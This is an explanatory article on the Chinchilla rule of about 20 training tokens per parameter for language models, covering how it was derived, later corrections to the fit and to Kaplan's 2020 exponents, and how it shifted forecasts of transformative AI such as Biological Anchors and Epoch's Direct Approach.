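# The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter and its use in AI forecasting

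## What did the Chinchilla study find, and what did it overturn?

The Chinchilla rule is a rule of thumb for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the rule, a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best model by training it on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rule comes from experiments that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2022, and is named after Chinchilla, the model DeepMind used to test its result. Engineers use the rule to plan training runs. Forecasters use it to estimate, from a guess about future computing power, how large future models will be and how much text they will need.

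### The allocation problem

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network has N parameters, which are adjustable numbers. During training, it processes D tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Strictly, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never wholly predictable.

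Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that nearly everyone now uses. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model costs about 2N operations for every token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. The total is therefore 6N per token, or

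C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The DeepMind team counted the operations in full for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the results were within 10% of the 6ND approximation.

A developer usually knows C in advance, from the number of chips and the weeks available. Fixing C also fixes the product of N and D, so a model with twice the parameters can train on only half the tokens. A very small model lacks the capacity to use all the text it gets, while a very large one runs out of compute before it has learned much. The compute-optimal split lies between these extremes and gives the lowest loss for that compute. Since a large run is too expensive to repeat, developers look for this split with small models and extrapolate using a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute.

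### The advice of 2020

Kaplan's team, most of it at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They concluded that the optimal model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, while the optimal number of training tokens D grows only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, though the figures usually given are 5.5 and 1.8. They reasoned that large models learn more from each token than small ones do, so the best use of compute is to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

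"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported that its trends could not hold indefinitely. If data grows much more slowly than compute, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss achievable with that much data. The paper estimated that this would happen at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and that its scaling laws would fail at or before that point.

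Developers followed the advice and in one respect went beyond it, by making models larger without adding training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) cited Kaplan's analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". All eight sizes of model in the series were trained on 300 billion tokens, including the largest, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). That was only 12.8% of the tokens DeepMind had collected, so a shortage of text was not the reason. Microsoft and Nvidia then trained Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing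 NLG 530B*).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Training compute rose about 2.7-fold from GPT-3 to MT-NLG, using the 6ND estimate. Under Kaplan's exponents, that increase implies about 30% more training data, but MT-NLG's developers used 10% less than GPT-3's.

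### Three estimates of the optimal split

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) re-examined how to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

One method used the envelope of the training curves. The team took a range of model sizes up to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They plotted each run's loss against the compute used so far. At 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size (N) and number of training tokens (D). A fit to these points showed N and D each growing as C^0.50, where C is compute.

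For the equal-compute curves, the team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving larger models fewer tokens. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a valley, and its lowest point marks the best size. The best model size (N) grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of training tokens (D) as compute to the power 0.51. Most of this work used MassiveText, DeepMind's own collection of web pages, books, news and code. The same analysis gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50 on a public web collection, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code alone.

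Lastly, the team fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for training on only D tokens. The best fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which implies exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D. (Later researchers found errors in this fit.)

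All three results are far from 0.73 and 0.27. They imply that training data should roughly double each time model size doubles, so ten times the compute should go to a model about three times larger trained on about three times as much text. This overturned the belief that extra compute should go mostly into extra parameters. Differences in how the two teams counted parameters and set up their small runs explain most of the disagreement.

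### Why the ratio is roughly constant

The fitted formula also shows where a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters comes from, and on what condition. With compute fixed, D equals C/(6N), and substituting this leaves a formula in N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, that is, where the derivative with respect to N is zero. This works out to

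αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, at the optimum a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Solving for each quantity gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G is the constant (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Dividing D by N gives the ratio:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the last exponent is zero and compute drops out. The optimal ratio is then (B/A)^(1/α) for a model of any size. If α is larger than β, the penalty for limited size shrinks faster than the penalty for limited data, so tokens have to grow faster than parameters to keep the two penalties in balance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats the problem in general form and also finds that size and data grow at comparable rates when the exponents are close. But even a small gap between the exponents matters over a large enough range of compute,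 as the projections that Hoffmann and colleagues published from each method show. The table gives the tokens per parameter that those projections imply for a compute-optimal model of each size.

| Model size | Envelope of training curves | Equal-compute curves | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

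The figure of 20 comes from the first two columns. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, call it the "20-to-1" heuristic. The fitted formula does not give a constant ratio. With its exponents of 0.46 and 0.54, the ratio rises by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute.

Liu and Gore (2026) make a theoretical case for equal exponents in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that α and β are both one third in present-day language models, whatever the details of the data. They trace the data exponent to the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and the size exponent to the way errors shrink as a network gets wider and deeper. The optimal ratio would then be (B/A)³, and they find that the Chinchilla runs agree well with it. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs verification.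 If they are right, the ratio should stay constant as compute grows, but it need not be 20, because A and B depend on the training data and the design of the network, and cubing B/A magnifies any change in it.

### The test against Gopher

The three methods gave a best model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The team chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

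Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, which was more than forecasters had expected of the best models by mid-2023. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four of 62 tasks. It also beat GPT-3 and MT-NLG on most of the tests for which the team had their scores. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so Chinchilla needed about a quarter as much compute per token as Gopher.

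The comparison with Gopher is not quite clean, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens, and more precise storage of its parameters during training. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and more precise storage clearly beat the Gopher set-up with no change in the ratio, so they probably account for part of Chinchilla's lead. A smaller trial better isolates the effect of the split between parameters and tokens. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, the team trained one model at about the size Kaplan's analysis recommended, 4.74 billion parameters, and one at about the size their own analysis recommended, 2.80 billion, keeping the two as alike as they could in other respects. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens against 35 billion for the larger,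 finished with the lower loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues listed three limitations themselves. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and nothing in between. This is a real gap, since Gopher's compute was about 190 times the largest budget among the equal-compute curves. They also saw the trend bend. On a logarithmic plot, the optimal model size rose more slowly at high compute than a straight line would have it, which suggests that the best large models may be smaller still, with more tokens per parameter. The last limitation concerns repetition: every run behind the estimates used less than one full pass over the available text. The rule therefore describes training on fresh text, and the study did not establish what happens when a developer runs out and has to repeat it. (Chinchilla itself did repeat some, going through its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times.)

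### Using the rule

The rule reduces to one line of arithmetic. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², and so

N = √(C/120) and D = 20 × √(C/120).

Dividing Gopher's training compute of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP by 120 gives 4.8 × 10²¹. The square root is about 69 billion parameters, which at 20 tokens per parameter means 1.4 trillion tokens. This is almost exactly the size of Chinchilla and its training set. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same steps give about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

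Extrapolating from Gopher to 10²⁶ FLOP with Kaplan's exponents gives a model of about 13 trillion parameters trained on only 1.25 trillion tokens. For the same compute, the Chinchilla rule calls for a model about one-fifteenth the size, trained on about 15 times as much text. Anyone projecting the growth of AI from the growth of compute therefore also had to forecast the supply of text.

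## How firm is the figure of 20 tokens per parameter?

The Chinchilla rule combines two claims that can fail separately. One is that parameters (N) and training tokens (D) should grow at equal rates as compute (C) grows. The other is that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. In the fitted loss formula, equal growth requires α = β, while the ratio itself also depends on A and B. Most later experiments have supported equal growth. The figure of 20 is less certain, with estimates ranging from about 10 to 60 depending on the text, the training set-up and the fitting method.

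### Why the 2020 study got a different answer

Kaplan's team had concluded that N should grow as C^0.73, so trusting the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.50 required an explanation for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every model, set for about 130 billion tokens, and took losses partway through training. After only 10 billion tokens, a model's learning rate was still high, so its loss was worse than it would have been under a schedule of the right length. Hoffmann's team showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the exponent.

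Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting the suspected causes in turn. They used more than 900 training runs and 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Their starting exponent of 0.835 is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team first measured. Kaplan's team then corrected for batch size (the number of tokens processed per update), which lowered their exponent to 0.73. The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a public collection of web text.

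| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Final layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimiser tuned instead, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every possible next token. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study but by about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the whole optimal run for some small models, so those models needed extra tokens to complete it. Kaplan also used a fixed batch of about half a million tokens,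 which left small models with only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size. This brought the exponent to 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so the Chinchilla result does not depend on learning-rate decay. They tuned these settings for runs at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, though their further analysis suggested little effect.

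Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token inside the network. These make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but a negligible part of a very large one. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Moving from Kaplan's type of schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies that it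 should fall.

The learning-rate explanation therefore failed both tests. The remaining explanation is miscounting in small models, made worse by poor settings for them. Miscounting accounts for nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's analysis but only 0.13 of the 0.34 drop in Porian's, which counted the final layer but not the input embeddings. Either way, Kaplan's result is no longer independent evidence against equal growth.

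### The correction to the third method

Two of the three methods Hoffmann's team used gave about 20 tokens per parameter for Gopher's compute budget. The third, a fitted loss formula, gave 60, with a best model size of 40 billion parameters. The team attributed the gap to a bend in the trend at high compute.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found a more mundane cause in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the data from a figure in the DeepMind paper that showed each training run as a dot, whose position gave the model's size and compute and whose colour gave its loss. They extracted the coordinates and colours from the image file and matched the colours to the printed scale, which gave each loss to within about 0.01. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they excluded five with very high losses and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and refitted the formula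 to the other 240.

| | E | A | B | α | β | Exponent for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.45 |
| Corrected fit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |

Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and at that scale the algorithm that searched for the best coefficients stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake made the results look far too precise. The original paper gave the exponent for N an interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish, and the team probably had fewer than 500. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Several later analyses had used the faulty coefficients, including some of Epoch's own, as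 Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged.

With the corrected coefficients, the best ratio for Gopher's compute is about 18 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. Including the five outliers raises the estimate to 25.6. But for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the data are consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40. At 10²⁶ FLOP, those limits correspond to a model of 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens and a model of 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens.

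### Why measured ratios differ

The parameter counts behind the original result were unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the sizes printed in the DeepMind paper differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. They refitted the data with three versions of the counts, and each gave a ratio of about 20. They then deliberately altered the counts to see how the ratio would change. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifts the ratio but leaves it constant across compute. Adding or subtracting a fixed number makes the ratio vary with compute, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Subtracting, the error Kaplan's team made by omitting embeddings, makes the best ratio fall as compute grows. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the rule. But they tested only how parameters were counted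 in DeepMind's runs, so their results cannot show that other text or model designs would give 20.

Studies using other text have found best ratios ranging from 10 to 30 tokens per parameter. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, found the best results at 20 to 30 on the Pile, an open collection drawn from 22 sources. Porian and colleagues found best ratios of 11 to 22 across their two datasets. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two newer web collections, with no significant trend as compute grew. Cleaner text may partly explain this lower ratio, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that found a lower ratio was best for higher-quality data.

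The figure of 20 also depends partly on the tokeniser DeepMind used, because a tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens from the same text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with the tokeniser, while the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant.

The estimated ratio depends on the formula used, even when it is fitted to the same training runs. Liu and Gore, who argue that α and β are both one third, estimate a ratio of 36.4 ± 2.1 from the reconstructed Chinchilla data when they give a network's width and depth separate terms. With a single term for size, their coefficients imply about 24. They get 60 ± 38 for the Pythia model family and 21.3 ± 0.5 for Farseer. The best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.51 in the Chinchilla data and C^0.52 in the Farseer data, which supports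 increasing model size and training tokens in equal proportion. The quoted errors understate the uncertainty, since changing the formula moves the Chinchilla estimate by several times its stated error.

Hoffmann's second method also has a flaw. It fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, but the true curve is not exactly a parabola. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this biases the estimate even on artificial data without noise. On published data for Meta's Llama 3, the method recommends too few parameters, which misallocates 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The researchers estimate that this wastes about $1.4 million of compute, which is small for a run of that size.

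### Does the ratio drift as compute grows?

A more serious challenge concerns the formula itself. Adding separate penalties for size and data implies that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs, and found that extra data helps larger models more. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power k:

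L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

Setting k = 1 gives the Chinchilla formula. The best fit to Farseer has k = 0.41, which cuts the average error in predicting the loss of larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%. Changing k changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β, and therefore the recommended ratio. The effect is only indirect, because the split that minimises the sum also minimises the sum raised to the power k.

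When the new formula is fitted to the Farseer data, the best ratio falls as C^−0.11, or by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. It falls slightly faster in two estimates that assume no formula for the loss. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all three approaches give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the standard Chinchilla formula fitted to the same data gives about 380. A forecaster using the lower ratios would predict a model of 290 to 410 billion parameters trained on 8 to 12 trillion tokens, rather than one of 94 billion trained on 36 trillion.

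This does not prove that the ratio falls. On Meta's runs, the new formula implies a ratio that rises with compute, and Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design. On the original Chinchilla runs, the new formula predicts about as well as the old one. The old formula also does not always give 380. Liu and Gore got 21 from Farseer with the same additive form, after fixing the exponents and dropping the 80 runs with the highest losses.

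Such fits are fragile because different coefficients can match the observed losses almost equally well. For instance, a higher floor E can offset a change in the exponents. The predictions of these alternative fits diverge outside the range of the data, and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the Farseer grid. A ratio of 20 is therefore a reasonable central guess for large runs, but no small-scale fit has yet established even whether the ratio rises or falls with compute. At fixed compute, the number of tokens varies with the square root of the ratio, so a tenfold error in the ratio causes only a roughly threefold error in the token forecast.

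### A flat optimum

These disagreements persist partly because the loss barely changes near its minimum. The table applies Epoch's corrected coefficients to Gopher's compute budget. The last column shows the share of that compute a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Loss above minimum | Compute wasted |
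|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (about Gopher's ratio) | 295 billion | 1.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 139 billion | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10 | 98 billion | 0.05% | 3% |
| 20 | 69 billion | under 0.01% | under 1% |
| 40 | 49 billion | 0.08% | 5% |
| 60 | 40 billion | 0.2% | 12% |
| 100 | 31 billion | 0.4% | 22% |
| 200 | 22 billion | 0.7% | 39% |

Halving or doubling the ratio from 20 wastes about 5% of the compute or less. Even the faulty third method, which gave 40 billion parameters, would have wasted only about 12%. The percentages for loss are all tiny because most of the loss is unavoidable and the rest falls slowly with compute, so the last column is a better guide to how much a wrong ratio matters.

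Dey and colleagues found the same flatness in experiments that varied the ratio for three small models. Losses were quite stable between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, and most of the differences were within the 0.35% by which loss varies from one run to the next at that scale, so noise alone can move the apparent optimum a long way. At a much higher ratio, about 107 tokens per parameter, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a loss roughly 1.8% above what Dey's scaling law predicts for the best split of the same compute.

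For the same compute, going from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter hardly changes the loss but doubles the amount of text needed. An error in the ratio therefore does little harm to a developer's model, but it can substantially change a forecast of the demand for text.

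## How did the finding change forecasts of transformative AI?

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions in March 2022, well before forecasters expected any model to do so. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted the best score at future dates, and their average was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. At the pace those forecasts imply, a model would have reached 67.6% only in early 2024. The new split between parameters and tokens explains only part of the surprise, since Gopher's 60.0% had already beaten the June 2022 forecast. But Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher without using more compute. It also had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so anyone who measured progress by model size would have expected a lower score.

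### Why forecasters stopped extrapolating parameter counts

Kaplan's 2020 study gave forecasters a reason to extrapolate parameter counts. If extra compute should go mostly into extra parameters, a model's size is a reasonable proxy for its performance. Nardo (2022) noted in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* that Jaime Sevilla and two colleagues cited the study in 2021 as one reason for charting parameter counts. Once the study's advice proved wrong, the same growth in compute implied a different rate of growth in model size.

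Nardo fitted trends to 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 and found that N × D, and therefore training compute, grew about 6.8-fold a year. The table shows how fast parameters and tokens grew, and how fast they would have grown under three other ways of splitting the same compute.

| Split of compute | Parameters, growth per year | Tokens, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual models | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
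| Kaplan's exponents | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Chinchilla's original fitted formula | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Equal growth | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |

If parameters grow 4.1-fold a year rather than 2.4-fold, models end up 13 times larger after five years. Forecasters therefore had to start from compute and work out the model size.

### More data for a brain-sized model

The best-known forecast of the time was Biological Anchors, published in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It used compute to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the industrial revolution. Model size was one of the intermediate steps in the calculation, and the median date was in the early 2050s.

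Cotra's main calculation starts from the brain. *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her figure for a human-level AI as 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. This includes a tenfold penalty, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. This speed determines roughly how many parameters the model has, and a scaling law then gives the number of examples it needs for training. Cotra also accounted for the length of each example, since a model that must plan for hours may need hours of activity before it learns whether it did well. Multiplying these quantities gives the training compute. The forecast date is the year when a developer could afford that much, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms.

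Chinchilla affects the scaling-law step. Cotra had assumed, largely from Kaplan's results, that the data needed (D) grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it would grow as N^1.8. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows in proportion to N, so compute grows as N². For a model 100,000 times larger than an existing one, the old assumption multiplies compute by 10⁹ and the new one by 10¹⁰, which is 10 times as much.

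Cotra's exponent of 0.8 was already fairly close to the new result, so the correction was much smaller than it could have been. Kaplan's exponents for compute-optimal training imply that data grows only as about N^0.37, where N is the number of parameters. Starting from that figure, the same step would have raised the compute requirement about 1,400-fold.

### Earlier or later?

Within days of DeepMind's paper, three forecasters disagreed about which way it should move the expected date of transformative AI. They were commenting on a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Jacob Hilton, a machine-learning researcher, calculated the tenfold increase above and concluded that it delayed transformative AI by a few years, to the extent that one trusted the part of Cotra's model that uses a scaling law. Some of her other estimates,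 such as the total computation of evolution, do not use one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that the date should move earlier. He argued that developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute, so a transformative model should also need fewer parameters than Cotra had assumed.

nostalgebraist thought that the real date should move earlier, provided that developers could find enough data, while the date in Cotra's model should move later. The model waits for an AI that costs about as much to run as a brain, and it gives no credit if smaller AIs improve in the meantime. Hilton answered that the finding would bring the real date forward by years only if it amounted to years of progress beyond what one already expected, which he doubted. nostalgebraist also recalled that Cotra had put a broad range on the data exponent, with substantial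 weight on 1 or more, so the finding mattered less to her model than it first seemed.

Forecasters disagree because the finding raises the compute needed to train a compute-optimal model of a given size but lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of Gopher's size, 280 billion parameters, needs 5.6 trillion training tokens. Gopher was trained on 300 billion, so the compute-optimal version takes about 19 times the compute. But with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, a smaller model trained on more data reaches Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

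When Cotra reviewed her forecast in 2022, she held model size fixed and listed the Chinchilla result among her reasons for later dates, because a model of brain size would need more data than she had assumed. Her median date still moved earlier, to 2040, mainly because she now thought AI would become transformative once it could automate most AI research, a lower bar than automating science in general. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of 10, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that alone roughly cancels the tenfold increase that Hilton calculated.

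It seems better to hold performance fixed, because the effects of an AI depend on what it can do. Brain size would be a good proxy only if evolution had balanced size and data as a compute-optimal developer would, and there is reason to doubt that it did. Giving a brain twice the data might mean a childhood twice as long, with more chance of dying before having children, whereas doubling tokens takes a developer the same compute as doubling parameters. Brains may therefore be larger than is compute-optimal for the data they receive, and a smaller AI could match them by training on more data. One could object that brains learn by a better method than neural networks do, but in that case the Chinchilla ratio is a poor guide to how much data a brain-sized AI would need.

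Nardo gave arguments for both earlier and later dates. The argument for earlier dates was that existing models were inefficient, so developers could improve them immediately without more compute. Nardo estimated that Google could have matched the loss of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, using a quarter of its compute. With the corrected coefficients, the same inputs give about half. The argument for later dates was that the Chinchilla formula predicts a higher loss than Kaplan's for most large models, which seems to imply slower progress. Nardo warned that this comparison could be misleading, because Kaplan's formula lets the loss fall towards zero, which is impossible for real text.

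The choice of biological anchor can also change whether the finding moves the forecast later or earlier. If transformative AI needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses, slower growth in parameters means a later date. With 100 trillion synapses, a common estimate, Nardo's trends give 2029 for the actual models and 2032 for models that follow the original Chinchilla formula. If transformative AI instead needs as much data as a person's evolutionary ancestors took in, which Nardo put at up to 146 trillion tokens, the date moves from 2030 to 2027. A third anchor, the words that one person encounters in 50 years, is of little use because GPT-3 had already trained on about 80 times as many tokens. Nardo's assumptions give about 3.7 billion tokens for this anchor, but the printed total is several hundred times too low because of an arithmetic slip.

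Nardo's last argument was that the human brain learns from far less data than language models do, so if data limits these models, there is plenty of room for better algorithms. One commenter objected that researchers can know improvement is possible without knowing how to achieve it, and another that new ideas are harder to predict than growth in compute. Nardo ranked the four arguments about timelines as the least certain of the eight implications in the post.

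### A timeline model built on the loss formula

In its Direct Approach, Epoch AI chose a level of performance and used the Chinchilla formula to estimate the compute needed to reach it. The test is whether a model can write scientific text that a judge cannot tell from a human scientist's. The gap between the model's loss and a perfect predictor's, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a model wrote the text. A perfect judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of 9 to 1, which takes about ln 9/(L − E), or 2.2/(L − E), tokens.

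Human judges need more text than a perfect judge to detect a model, so Epoch AI multiplied the number of tokens a perfect judge needs by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. It then chose 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper, as the amount of text a model must write without being detected by a human. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, which is equivalent to about 400 for a perfect judge. L − E must therefore fall to about 0.0055, from about 0.16 for a model like Chinchilla.

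The compute needed to close that gap depends heavily on the exponents α and β. For compute-optimal training, it is proportional to (L − E) raised to the power −(α+β)/(αβ), which is about −6.5 with DeepMind's original coefficients and −5.6 with the corrected ones. Fooling the judge for twice as long requires halving L − E, which takes about 91 times the compute under the original fit and 49 times under the corrected one. In this example, the total compute is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the original coefficients and 8 × 10³¹ with the corrected ones, a difference of more than 300-fold.

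Convergence Analysis, which studies AI scenarios, ran Epoch's published code with both sets of coefficients and reported the effect on the full model in *Now THIS is forecasting*.

| | Original coefficients | Corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute needed | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |

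These dates are later than Epoch AI's published results, which use different settings and have a median of 2029. Epoch treats the compute requirement as an upper bound because an AI might transform science without imitating human papers. Its published version therefore shrinks the part of each estimate above 10²⁵ FLOP to five-sevenths of its size on a logarithmic scale.

Assumptions about the judge affect the forecast even more than the coefficients do. Convergence Analysis tested them in an interactive version with a median of 2033. Raising the required length of text tenfold moved the median to 2057, and assuming that human judges were only two to five times slower than perfect ones moved it to 2076. Both quantities come from polls of Epoch's staff, not measurements. The calculation also extrapolates the scaling law far beyond its data, since DeepMind's largest test, Chinchilla itself,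 used less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

### How large a gain was it?

The Chinchilla finding can also be compared with other improvements in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a developer in 2023 needed 3,360 times less compute to match the performance of older methods, extrapolating from small experiments to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The switch from LSTMs (older networks that read text one token at a time) to transformers (the type behind current language models) contributed a factor of 352, and the switch from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7. The LSTM comparison is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two networks' scaling exponents by 25% either way puts the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

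Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold figure rather than measuring it in an experiment. They assumed the original Chinchilla formula was correct, computed the loss of a model trained according to Kaplan's advice, and then found how much compute would reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and training tokens. The table extends their calculation to other compute budgets and repeats it with the corrected coefficients.

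| Training compute | Gain, original coefficients | Gain, corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18-fold | 8-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130-fold | 39-fold |

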